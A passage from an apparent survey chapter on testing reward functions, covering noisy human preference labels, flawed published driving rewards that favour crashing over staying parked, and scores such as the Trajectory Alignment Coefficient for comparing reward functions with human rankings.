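Fatigue may make human judgements less reliable. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, where agreement also fell most steeply. Two of the three annotators accounted for most of the long runs. This is consistent with tired people labelling without much thought, though later batches may also have contained more texts of the same kind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues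 also suspect fatigue, because people they had taught to calculate regret found it harder to stay focused than people taught the simpler partial return.

### Answers with no preference behind them

All of this assumes that a person has a preference and sometimes reports it badly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that some answers reflect no prior preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. People often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and sometimes they form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

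Ghafouri and colleagues found that people rated the same or equivalent content inconsistently in two datasets. In PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, one person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another person rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another that differed only in wording. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

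The researchers sorted 44 cases of conflicting PRISM ratings for identical exchanges, attributing 57% to the absence of any real preference and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. The cases were chosen because their ratings conflicted by at least 15 points, so these percentages do not show how common ratings without a real preference are overall. A 100-point scale is also a demanding test of consistency, since someone who rates a greeting at 50 one day and 100 the next might still choose it over a rude reply every time.

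Wu tested more directly how well people know their own choices. After participants picked the better of two chatbot replies, a new page sometimes presented the reply they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. In 91% of 200 such swaps, participants did not object. One had chosen a reply linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the swapped-in reply, which called Lucifer a planet. Participants who missed a swap may still have had a preference, since the new page never showed the two replies side by side and some people's justifications still described the reply they had originally chosen.

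Defenders of preference data reply that a preference formed on the spot still contains information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A over B in 75% of settings, that is a weak preference an engineer can use. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one option is clearly better, as when one car crashes and the other doesn't.

A second reply is that individual noise averages out. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected choices between ways of placing adverts in chatbot replies, repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the preferences from each. The estimates matched almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.97 and 0.98. The pooled preferences are therefore reproducible and not just random noise, but they could still reflect the wording or layout, because a bias that everyone shares would be just as reproducible.

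Defenders can also build inconsistency into the statistical model. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, treat each user as partly flipping a coin:

P(choose A) = ½ + η(p − ½)

Here p is the chance that an attentive person prefers A, and η ranges from 0 for random choice to 1 for full attention. Choices alone are not enough to determine both values. If users choose A 60% of the time, they may be fully attentive with a mild preference for A (p = 0.6, η = 1), or they may all prefer A when attentive but be attentive only a fifth of the time (p = 1, η = 0.2). Cai and Li address this by comparing replies from a stronger and a weaker language model, after experts have estimated how often the stronger one should win.

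Ghafouri and colleagues object that real inconsistency is biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look both strict and consistent. Inattention may also explain some of it, although the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. It is not yet known whether removing these annotators produces better reward models. The argument is strongest for unfamiliar, value-laden or trivial comparisons. For these, an engineer should at least offer "can't tell" as an answer and repeat some of the questions.

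### How label errors change an agreement rate

Suppose that each pair does have a right answer, and that a reward function gets a share a of the pairs right while a share e of the human labels are wrong. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the first happens on a share a(1 − e) of pairs and the second on (1 − a)e, so

observed agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

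With a = 0.9 and e = 0.25, this is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, so a reward function that is right 90% of the time appears to be right only 70% of the time.

| Reward function is right on | No label errors | 10% of labels wrong | 25% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 74% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Label errors also make the measured differences between reward functions smaller. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a 10-point difference in accuracy becomes a 5-point difference in agreement with the labels, which is harder to detect.

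An engineer who knows the error rate can reverse the calculation:

a = (observed agreement − e) / (1 − 2e)

A retest estimates e, such as the 20% derived above, but it misses mistakes that people make consistently. If three people err independently, taking the majority of their labels would cut an error rate of 25% to about 16%, at three times the price.

The independence assumption fails when the reward function is wrong more often on the pairs that people tend to mislabel. Suppose the reward function is always right on the easy half of the pairs, where 5% of labels are wrong, and right 80% of the time on the hard half, where 45% of labels are wrong. Overall, a is still 0.9 and e is still 0.25, but observed agreement is now 74%. An engineer who put 74% into the formula would conclude that the reward function was right on 98% of pairs.

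Errors on close pairs also harm training more than errors on clear ones. Wu reversed 30% of the labels used to train two reward models. The models learned almost nothing when the closest pairs were reversed, but still learned most of what they otherwise would have when the clearest pairs were reversed. Reversing 10% of labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so random errors were hard to notice.

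Shared biases also violate the assumption. If a reward function and the people judging replies both favour confident ones, they will make the same mistakes, and these will count as agreement. With a = 0.9 and e = 0.25, agreement could be as low as 65% if the reward function and the labels were never wrong on the same pair, or as high as 85% if the labels were wrong on every pair the reward function got wrong.

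## Finding single comparisons a reward function gets wrong

Label errors make an average agreement rate hard to interpret, but on some pairs people almost never err or disagree. For example, a parked car is clearly better than a crashed one, so there is no need for a panel of raters. An engineer can test a reward function on such a pair without training a policy, by adding up the rewards along each trajectory. If the better trajectory doesn't have the higher return, the reward function has a fault.

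### A crash against a parked car

Knox and colleagues applied this test to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, and examined ten of them closely. They usually had to write to the researchers for details, because only one of the ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a drive.

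The test compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the calculation (in the tenth paper's task, a collision appears to be impossible). Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. Here are three of the seven, followed by the two that passed:

| Task | Penalty for the collision | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives safely |
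|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving (2017) | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving (2020) | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | about 2,326 | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The 2017 reward function gives one point per metre of progress. The crashing car travels 500 metres and gains 3 points for speeding up. It loses 2 points for leaving its lane and almost nothing for the damage. The collision penalty would have to exceed 501 points for this drive to rank below staying parked.

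To calculate these returns, Knox and colleagues guessed a trip length of one kilometre where a paper gave none. They also left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. They invite readers to try other assumptions, but expect the same broad result. One of the seven reward functions was for a racing video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

A single mismatch proves that a reward function is misaligned, as long as people agree about the pair and the returns are correct. It doesn't show which term needs changing, and it measures the severity of the fault only roughly, through how strongly people feel about the pair. It also doesn't prove that a trained agent will crash. All nine reward functions rank a safe arrival highest, so an agent that masters the task may drive well. The fault matters when the agent can't reach the best outcome, as in Gleave and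 colleagues' example of an agent that moves to the user's last choice when the first is unreachable. Under the 2017 reward function, an agent that crashes on every trip scores 501 points more per trip than one that stays parked.

Thirteen of the 19 papers used *reward shaping*, meaning that some of their rewards were hints about how to drive, such as penalties for changing lanes or for any steering away from straight ahead. Of the eight shaped reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined closely, none explicitly separated the hints from the true objective. It is often easy to think of a pair that shows the problem with a hint. For example, a car that changes lanes to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room is driving better than one that stays in its lane, but a lane-change penalty lowers its reward.

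Engineers can also build a pair from bad behaviour they have already seen. They take the recorded trajectory, change it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and compute both returns. For example, if a car drives in circles to collect points for progress, they can compare that drive with one that goes straight to the destination. A higher return for the circling drive suggests that the problem is a loophole in the reward function rather than a fault in the learning algorithm.

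### Indifference points and kilometres per collision

Two reward functions ranked the crash below staying parked, but so would any reward function with a large enough crash penalty. Comparing gambles shows whether the penalty is large enough for real driving. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the *indifference point*, the chance of success p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

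G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

In the earlier example, with returns of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, this becomes 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p). So 60p = 50 and p = 5/6, which gives the limit of one crash in six trips.

Rearranging the equation gives the number of successful trips for each crash at the indifference point:

p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crashes)] / [G(arrives) − G(parked)]

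The level of risk depends on the ratio of the loss from crashing to the gain from arriving, both measured relative to staying parked. Here that ratio is 50/10, or five. Doubling the reward for arrival therefore has much the same effect as halving the penalty for a crash.

To compare reward functions with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted the indifference point into a distance:

kilometres per collision = [p / (1 − p) + 0.5] × trip length

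The extra 0.5 is the half trip the car covers before it crashes. If each trip is 10 km long, the result is 5.5 × 10 = 55 km per collision.

For the intersection reward function, the loss from crashing is 9.1 and the gain from arriving is 1.8, which gives about five successful trips per crash. Each trip is only about 20 metres, so this comes to 0.11 km per collision. The reward function for driving through a crowd requires about 25 successes per crash on trips of 40 metres, or 1.02 km per collision. (The paper prints a return of −515.71 for this crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The reward formula gives about −2,342, and that is the value that produces 1.02 km.)

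Human drivers crash far less often. Knox and colleagues estimated how far US drivers travel per police-reported collision. They included a rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds, assuming they crash 37 times as often as sober drivers of that age. Even the stricter of the two reward functions ranks driving above staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. The crash rates of sober and drunk teenagers roughly bracket the risk American society accepts, since it lets 16-year-olds drive but bans drunk driving.

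The comparison is a little unfair to the reward functions because their trips consist entirely of difficult driving, while the human figures include long stretches of empty road and leave out unreported scrapes. But the results are just as alarming per trip, since few people would ride in a car that crashed at every sixth intersection.

The indifference point also depends on details outside the reward function. The parked car at the intersection loses 0.01 points per step until a 20-second time limit, for a total of 1 point. Other scenarios in the same paper have a 60-second limit. If nothing else changed, the parked car would lose 3 points with that limit, and driving would rank above staying parked even if up to about one trip in three ended in a crash. A designer who gave the car more time to cross safely would also make the reward function more favourable to dangerous driving.

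Gambles can reveal faults unrelated to crashes. Suppose a car's reward is the fraction of its route that it completes. One taxi service always stops halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both have an expected return of 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels, and most passengers would surely agree.

### Would harsher penalties stop the agent from learning?

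A drunk teenage driver crashes roughly once every 2,000 km, or once every 100,000 trips through the intersection. By the formula above, the crash penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to match even that crash rate.

An obvious objection is that no agent could learn from such a reward function. An agent crashes often early in training, so never moving would score higher than its current policy, and the algorithm would converge on that. Lenient penalties let the agent gather the experience it needs to improve.

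Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the objective with the method of teaching it. An agent that already drives well can learn from a harsher penalty than a beginner can, so a penalty that suits a beginner will be too weak later. But the objective should not change with the driver's skill. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or writing down the true penalty and training with a smaller one that gradually rises to it. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the best policy is the one the designer wanted.

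This answers the objection in principle, but they did not train an agent this way and list doing so as future work. Practical obstacles could also remain, such as *clipping*, which Knox warns about in the lecture. Clipping cuts off rewards outside a fixed range, so if the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of a million for a collision counts no more than a reward of 1 for arriving. In any case, the objection is a reason to train with a lenient penalty for a while, not to treat the lenient reward function as a correct description of good driving.

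Designers still have to choose the right penalty. One option, proposed by Knox and colleagues, is to express every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Using money would replace arbitrary weights with figures that people can dispute openly, though many outcomes of driving have no agreed price.

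### Why experts write rewards that fail

The driving papers might reflect the habits of only one field, so Booth and colleagues watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, write reward functions for their grid world. In it, an agent must drink before it can eat and should go hungry for as few steps as possible. The participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The designers of the ten best agents would receive a $10 bonus.

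To test a reward function without involving a learning algorithm, Booth and colleagues computed its best policy directly and compared that policy's score on the real task with the best possible score. Of the submitted reward functions, 83% were correct when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% were correct when they were in opposite corners. More than half of the experts had therefore failed to describe a simple task in full.

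The experts' reasoning aloud suggests why. Of the 30, 83% set the rewards by judging how good each situation was on its own. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and relieving thirst matters more than relieving hunger. The resulting rewards were:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −1 | 0.3 |
| **Not hungry** | −0.35 | 1 |

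As a ranking of situations, this looks sensible. But the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever.

Adding up the rewards for two trajectories shows the problem. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. With good luck, the agent walks to the food without getting thirsty (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eats for ten steps (10), then becomes thirsty and walks back (−9). This trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps. Staying at the water for 28 steps earns 8.4, although the agent never eats. If the food were only three steps away, a trip with the same ten meals would earn 7.9 over 16 steps, against 4.8 for staying. The same four reward values can therefore rank the trajectories correctly in one layout but not in another, and designers who test only the layout with nearby food will miss the fault.

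Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits each situation. One of them pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would encourage the agent to collect points at the water instead of looking for food. But this participant's own reward function gave 0.5 for that situation and failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

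Knox gives a simpler example of the same mistake. An agent earns 1 for each step towards a goal and 0 for any other step. Each reward is reasonable on its own, but the agent can earn more by stepping back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Knox recommends choosing rewards whose total has a plain meaning. With a reward of −1 for every step until the goal, the total is minus the time taken, so maximising it means arriving as fast as possible.

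Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts (68%) *overfitted* their reward functions, meaning they tuned them to a particular algorithm or its settings. All 22 had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout. Each of the 15 had earlier tried a reward function that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward function that averaged 138,092 points with the algorithm DDQN for one that averaged 1,031.

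The 68% is weaker evidence than the 53% because "clearly better" meant a lead of 20,000 points over 5,000 practice runs, which is only four more steps without hunger in each 200-step run. A lead with any one of the three algorithms was enough. Even so, much of the tuning was unnecessary. The agents could have learned from a plain reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97% of participants added hints.

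People without AI training also make mistakes, with goals as well as rewards. In *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), 15 people watched videos of robots and a self-driving car and tried to specify the behaviour they saw. Each person described three tasks, once as a *goal* (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and once as a table of rewards. They got 82% of the goals and 53% of the rewards wrong. The usual error with goals was to include something that was true only along the way, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down.

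The advantage of rewards disappeared in two follow-ups. When the videos highlighted facts that stopped being true, five new participants got 27% of goals and 33% of rewards wrong. When 15 others scored facts alone, with no actions to choose, they got 33% of both wrong. People still preferred goals, which took them an average of 82 seconds in the main study, compared with 149 for rewards.

Other participants did the reverse task, choosing which of three videos showed the behaviour a correct reward table would produce, and 91% of their answers were right. The tasks were simple and had no randomness, and choosing among three videos is easier than inventing numbers. Still, the gap suggests that people who can't write a good reward function may be able to spot a bad one when they see concrete behaviour next to it.

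Rani and colleagues also found a reason not to rely on one example of good behaviour. Four of the 45 reward tables in the main study counted as correct because no behaviour scored higher than the one in the video, even though different behaviour would have scored just as high.

### Driving metrics against human raters

Recent driving research tests harder judgements than whether a crash is bad. It concerns *metrics*, which researchers use to score a car's planned path. A metric ranks trajectories as a reward function does, so the same comparisons can expose its faults.

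The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), a widely used metric, typically rates a path covering the next four seconds. It averages scores for qualities such as progress, comfort and lane keeping, then multiplies the average by penalties for serious violations. An at-fault collision can reduce the total to zero, while a stationary car still earns points for comfort and lane keeping. EPDMS therefore passes the test that seven published reward functions failed.

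It does much less well on everyday judgement. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the paths of trained human drivers, which averaged only 0.90 to 0.92 out of 1. The drivers lost points mainly for progress and lane keeping. A car fails on lane keeping if it is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, even when passing a stopped vehicle. It loses progress points for slowing down, even when caution is sensible.

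Song and colleagues then built 1,166 test pairs, each with a human driver's path and an alternative from a fixed library. EPDMS agreed with the human label on only 41.4% of them, which is worse than guessing. But they had chosen pairs on which they expected the metric to fail. In 503 pairs, the alternative made more progress and both paths otherwise had perfect scores, so EPDMS was bound to rank the alternative higher. The annotator preferred the human driver's path in 304 of these pairs, so EPDMS could agree on only 40% of them. The result proves that the metric has faults of this kind, but not that it is wrong about most driving.

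The labels came from one person, the paper's main author, who discarded pairs that seemed too ambiguous. Nobody measured whether other drivers would agree with the labels. This matters little when judging a crash, but more when judging whether a car was too cautious.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removed more ambiguous pairs from the same test set. On the 862 that remained, EPDMS agreed with the labels 56.5% of the time, so an agreement rate on hand-picked pairs depends heavily on who picks them. Choosing the path closer to the human driver's agreed with the labels more often, 70.5% of the time. But one path in every pair was the human driver's, so this method always chooses it, and the 70.5% is how often the labels favoured the human. The method therefore can't help find bad human driving.

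To test for that, Sun and colleagues collected human driving that scored badly under the EPDMS rules and asked annotators whether it was reasonable in context. They divided the recordings into 33,577 two-second windows. Based on the annotators' verdicts, only 15.3% of these were failures, and the rest were reasonable. On a test set of 1,083 windows, a randomly chosen reasonable window had about a 58% chance of scoring higher under EPDMS than an unreasonable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

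Their own evaluator, DriveJudge, uses a model that interprets images and text to select the rules that apply to a scene, then calculates the score from those rules alone. If a car has to leave its lane to get around roadworks, DriveJudge can leave out the lane-keeping rule. This raised the 58% to 79%, and agreement on the 862 pairs to 82.8%. Two general-purpose models judging the pairs without special training reached only about 55%, so the improvement didn't come just from adding a model that can interpret images.

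*WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset from the self-driving company Waymo, contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations and scores a planned path by how closely it matches paths that people have rated. Song and colleagues report that raters score three reference paths for each situation, so more than one way of driving can count as good. They object that this approach is expensive to extend, and that without a public scoring guide nobody can tell what separates a 7 from an 8.

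Nobody has yet shown that DriveJudge would make a good reward function. Sun and colleagues tested it only on recorded scenes, where other road users don't react to the car, and left training a driving policy on its scores to future work. Such a policy could learn to exploit situations where DriveJudge wrongly ignores a rule. The tests may not reveal these errors, because the test pairs contain only paths from human drivers and a fixed library.

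## Scoring how far a reward function agrees with a person

One bad pair proves that a reward function is flawed, but most hand-written reward functions are. An engineer choosing between two flawed candidates, or checking the effect of a changed weight, needs to know which version is closer to what the person wants. In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) for this purpose. It scores the agreement between a person's ranking of trajectories and the returns that a reward function gives them, on a scale from −1 to 1.

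### Concordant pairs, discordant pairs and ties

The engineer starts with a set of pairs that a person has compared. For each pair, the engineer calculates both returns (or expected returns, if the items are gambles) and notes which is higher. The formula uses four counts:

- P is the number of *concordant* pairs, where the person and the reward function rank the same item higher.
- Q is the number of *discordant* pairs, where they rank opposite items higher.
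- X₀ is the number of pairs with equal returns, although the person prefers one item.
- Y₀ is the number of pairs that the person calls equal, although the returns differ.

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

The formula excludes pairs that are tied in both orderings. A score of 1 means the two orderings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs are equal.

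In the earlier driving example, the returns were 10 for arriving safely, 4 for the gamble with a 10% chance of a crash, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A cautious person would rank arriving first, then staying parked, the gamble and crashing. Five of the six pairs are concordant. The other is discordant because the reward function ranks the gamble above staying parked. There are no ties, so the score is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) = 4/6, or about 0.67.

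When there are no ties, TAC equals twice the agreement rate minus 1. An agreement rate of about 83% gives a TAC of 0.67, and 50% gives 0. Random label errors pull TAC towards 0, so if a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward function scores about 0.5.

The two measures differ in how they treat ties. Suppose the engineer switches to a simpler reward function that gives 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else. The crash and the parked car now tie at 0, and the gamble has an expected return of 0.9. Four pairs are concordant, one is discordant and one is tied by the reward function alone, so the score is 3 / √(6 × 5), or 0.55. The tie lowers the score less than a wrong ranking would, since the score would be 0.67 if the reward function had ranked that pair correctly and 0.33 if it had ranked it wrongly.

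A reward function can rarely match a person who answers "tie", because returns are often long decimals that are almost never exactly equal. If a person calls two of six pairs equal and the reward function gets the other four right, the score is 4 / √(4 × 6), or 0.82, even though the reward function never contradicts a preference. This makes it hard to compare scores from two people who answer "tie" at different rates. A reward function that gives every trajectory the same return has no score, because the formula divides by zero.

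### Changes that leave the score the same

Two reward functions can look very different and still lead to the same best policy. A useful score should not depend on which version the engineer happened to write. One common source of such differences is *potential-based shaping*, a way of adding hints that speed up learning. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which is a rough guess at how promising it is. The reward for moving from one state to the next then increases by

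γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The agent gains for moving to a more promising state and loses for moving to a less promising one. The reason this doesn't affect TAC is that almost all of the hints cancel out when added up. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The second step's hint is discounted by γ, so it adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, the next step cancels the term in Φ(s₂), and so on. If the trajectory continues forever, discounting shrinks the last remaining term to zero (assuming the potentials are bounded), which leaves

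new return = old return − Φ(s₀)

The hints thus change the return by an amount that depends only on the starting state. If two trajectories start in the same state, both returns change by the same amount, so their order stays the same. The same holds for gambles with the same distribution over starting states, because their average returns change by the same amount. Concordant pairs therefore stay concordant, ties stay tied, and the score doesn't change.

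The argument fails when the starting points differ. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the destination in kilometres. Car A starts 2 km away and earns a return of 10, while car B starts 6 km away and earns 8. With the hints, A's return becomes 10 + 2 = 12 and B's becomes 8 + 6 = 14. The order flips because B has further to go and so collects more points for progress. Muslimani and colleagues prove that whenever two starting distributions differ, some potential reverses the order of the two gambles, so a shared start is both sufficient and necessary to guarantee that the order is preserved.

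Cutting trajectories short also weakens the guarantee, because the discounted potential of the final state no longer shrinks to zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 13% of that potential remains after 200 steps. The fraction is far larger for a two-second clip, so shaping can reverse the order of two clips that start in the same state but end in different ones.

TAC also stays the same if the engineer multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. Adding the same constant to each reward leaves TAC unchanged too, but again only if trajectories never end. If their lengths vary, the constant can change their order, as it did for the delivery robot.

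### What a high score can hide

TAC gives every pair equal weight, regardless of its importance. A reward function that ranks 99 of 100 pairs correctly scores (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98, whether its one mistake is to misorder two nearly identical lane changes or to rank a fatal crash above a parked car.

A high score on a full ranking can hide an even worse fault. Ranking 100 trajectories gives 4,950 pairs. Suppose a reward function orders 99 of the trajectories perfectly but puts the fatal crash, which should be last, at the top. Only the 99 pairs that include the crash are discordant, so the score is still 0.96. But a learning algorithm seeks the highest return, which this reward function gives to the crash.

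Engineers could give severe mistakes more weight, but then someone has to decide how much worse a death is than a jerky lane change, and that same difficulty made the reward function hard to write. A simpler precaution is to keep a short list of comparisons that any acceptable reward function must get right, and to use TAC only to choose among the candidates that pass. The list should include gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes.

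Like the agreement rate, the TAC depends heavily on which trajectories the engineer picks. In the driving example, it is 1 without the gamble, 0.67 with it, and −1 if the person compares only the gamble and the parked car. A TAC of 0.67 is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the trajectories compared.

Muslimani and colleagues advise sampling different kinds of behaviour, for instance by recording people doing the task or agents partly trained on different reward functions. In their grid world, scores from 12 trajectories chosen for variety tracked those from 1,200 fairly well.

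Even a large sample of trajectories can leave out important behaviour. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses TAC to compare new reward functions with a *ground-truth* reward, which the experiment treats as correct. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a reward function that a language model wrote from a realistic description of the goals had a TAC of 0.27. A method that used the same description to label preferences, then learned the reward weights from those labels, produced one with a TAC of 0.85. Each score came from 500 trajectories with the same starting state, recorded at different stages while an agent trained on the ground-truth reward. These trajectories should range from clumsy to skilful, but they all come from training on the right task. An agent trained on a faulty reward function might find a loophole that none of them contains.

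Comparisons between methods need a common sample too. Kharyal and colleagues used TAC to compare five ways of learning a reward function, calculating it on the trajectories encountered during training. Their own method scored highest on a walking task (0.72) and a standing task (0.63), but on a running task it scored 0.60 while three others scored between 0.81 and 0.88. If each method's agent encountered different trajectories, part of these gaps could come from the samples rather than the reward functions.

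TAC also assumes that the person's preferences are transitive. Returns are numbers, so ranking by return is always transitive. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can match more than two of the three preferences, and the best possible score is 0.33. An engineer who sees this score may waste time adjusting weights when the inconsistent preferences are what limit it.

### Tests that require every success to beat every failure

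Some engineers use a stricter test, which a reward function fails if it makes a single mistake. The test suits systems in which a language model writes reward functions as code, because these systems can produce candidates much faster than anyone can train agents on them. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, CARD. In CARD, a reward function is *order-preserving* if every successful trajectory has a higher average return per step than every failed one. The test needs no human judgements, because the simulator records whether the robot completed its task.

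CARD trains an agent on its first reward function to get trajectories, then applies the test to each revision. If a revision fails, CARD skips training and gives the language model the share of comparisons the revision got right, along with details of two trajectories. In a door-unlocking task, the language model responded to this feedback by adding a large reward for success, and the trained agent then succeeded much more often.

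Under the strict definition, a reward function that gets even one pair in 100 wrong fails, however high its TAC. In practice, CARD accepts any reward function with an accuracy above 80%, which corresponds to a TAC of 0.6 when there are no ties. This reintroduces the problem that the strict test avoids. Ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs, and a reward function that ranks one failure above all ten successes gets only ten pairs wrong. If accuracy is the share of correct pairs, this reward function passes with 90%.

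CARD uses the average reward per step because episodes often end as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed attempts have more time to collect rewards. But the agent learns to maximise the total, not the average. Suppose a robot can finish in 10 steps with a reward of 2 per step, or hover near the goal for 100 steps with a reward of 1 per step. The reward function passes CARD's check because finishing has the higher average, but an agent trained on it would learn never to finish, because hovering earns a total of 100 and finishing earns only 20.

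The test is also coarse, because it never compares two failures. The crash and the parked car would both count as failed trips, so a reward function could rank them either way and still pass. People often care about such differences. In the spacecraft study described below, the person judging the clips preferred a quick crash that saved fuel to a long hover before an inevitable crash.

CARD worked well as a way to save computing. On 10 of 12 simulated robot tasks, agents trained on its reward functions did about as well as or better than agents trained on expert-written ones. It processed about 14,000 tokens (word fragments) of language-model text per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka, which tries 16 candidates at a time. Performance dropped on the three tasks where Sun and colleagues tested CARD without the feedback from failed order tests.

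A later system replaced pass or fail with a grade. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, start with a single expert demonstration and a collection of recorded trajectories of unknown quality. They also make noisy copies of the demonstration by randomly disturbing its observations and actions, leaving the last step alone because it often decides whether the attempt succeeded. The *dominance score* is the average of two shares:

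- the share of recorded trajectories whose return is no higher than the expert's
- the share of noisy copies whose return is lower than the expert's

If the expert matches or beats 90% of the recorded trajectories and beats 70% of the noisy copies, the dominance score is 0.8. Both comparisons allow a small tolerance. PROF then has a language model compare the highest- and lowest-scoring reward functions and improve the best one.

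The dominance score tests only whether a reward function ranks the expert's demonstration highest. Knox and colleagues could calculate returns for nine driving reward functions, and all nine ranked a safe arrival above both crashing and staying parked. If the safe arrival were the demonstration and the other two drives were the recorded trajectories, all nine would get full marks for that half of the score, including the seven that rank a crash above staying parked.

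### Choosing between reward functions with the score

To test whether such a score helps designers make better decisions, Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 people who described themselves as reinforcement learning practitioners. All had done research in the field, and three had used it professionally. The task used a four-by-four version of the food-and-water grid world that Booth and colleagues studied.

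Participants read the rules, took a short quiz and, in most cases, played the game. They then studied 12 video clips of agents, along with a ranking that they believed came from an expert on the task. Each person made four choices in each of three conditions, picking which of two reward functions better reflected the expert's preferences. In one condition they saw only the two reward functions, in another they also saw each function's TAC, and in a third they saw the TAC and a plot comparing the expert's ranking with the reward function's. They could look at the clips and the expert's ranking in all three.

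The researchers trained agents on both reward functions, using three learning algorithms and many settings, and compared how long the agents went without hunger to decide which function was better. Averaging over the algorithms made the result depend less on any one of them. Such dependence was the problem in Booth and colleagues' tests.

| | Reward functions only | With TAC | With TAC and plot |
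|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better reward function | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload (1 to 7, lower is easier) | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time taken | 11.0 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes |

The improvement in choices was statistically significant both with the score alone (p = 0.01) and with the plot (p = 0.006). Participants also reported a significantly lower workload (p = 0.003 and p = 0.02) on a modified version of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. The differences in time had p-values of 0.04 and 0.07, which Muslimani and colleagues did not count as significant because they were making several comparisons at once. The times also do not include producing the expert's ranking, which a real team would have to do first.

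Without the score, 55% of participants did no better than guessing, but three chose correctly every time. Six took longer without the score than with it and still made worse choices. Most participants (73%) liked the version with the plot best. One explained that the plot showed which trajectories the reward function ranked differently from the expert. Two liked the score on its own least, because a single number hid too much detail.

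The study's main weakness is that it had no expert. The researchers ranked the 12 clips by how long each agent went without hunger, which is also how they decided which reward function was better. The ranking therefore had no errors and matched the test's criterion exactly. A real expert would make mistakes and might care about something other than hunger. The study shows that people choose better when they have an accurate summary of the true goal, but it does not show how much a score based on human judgements would help.

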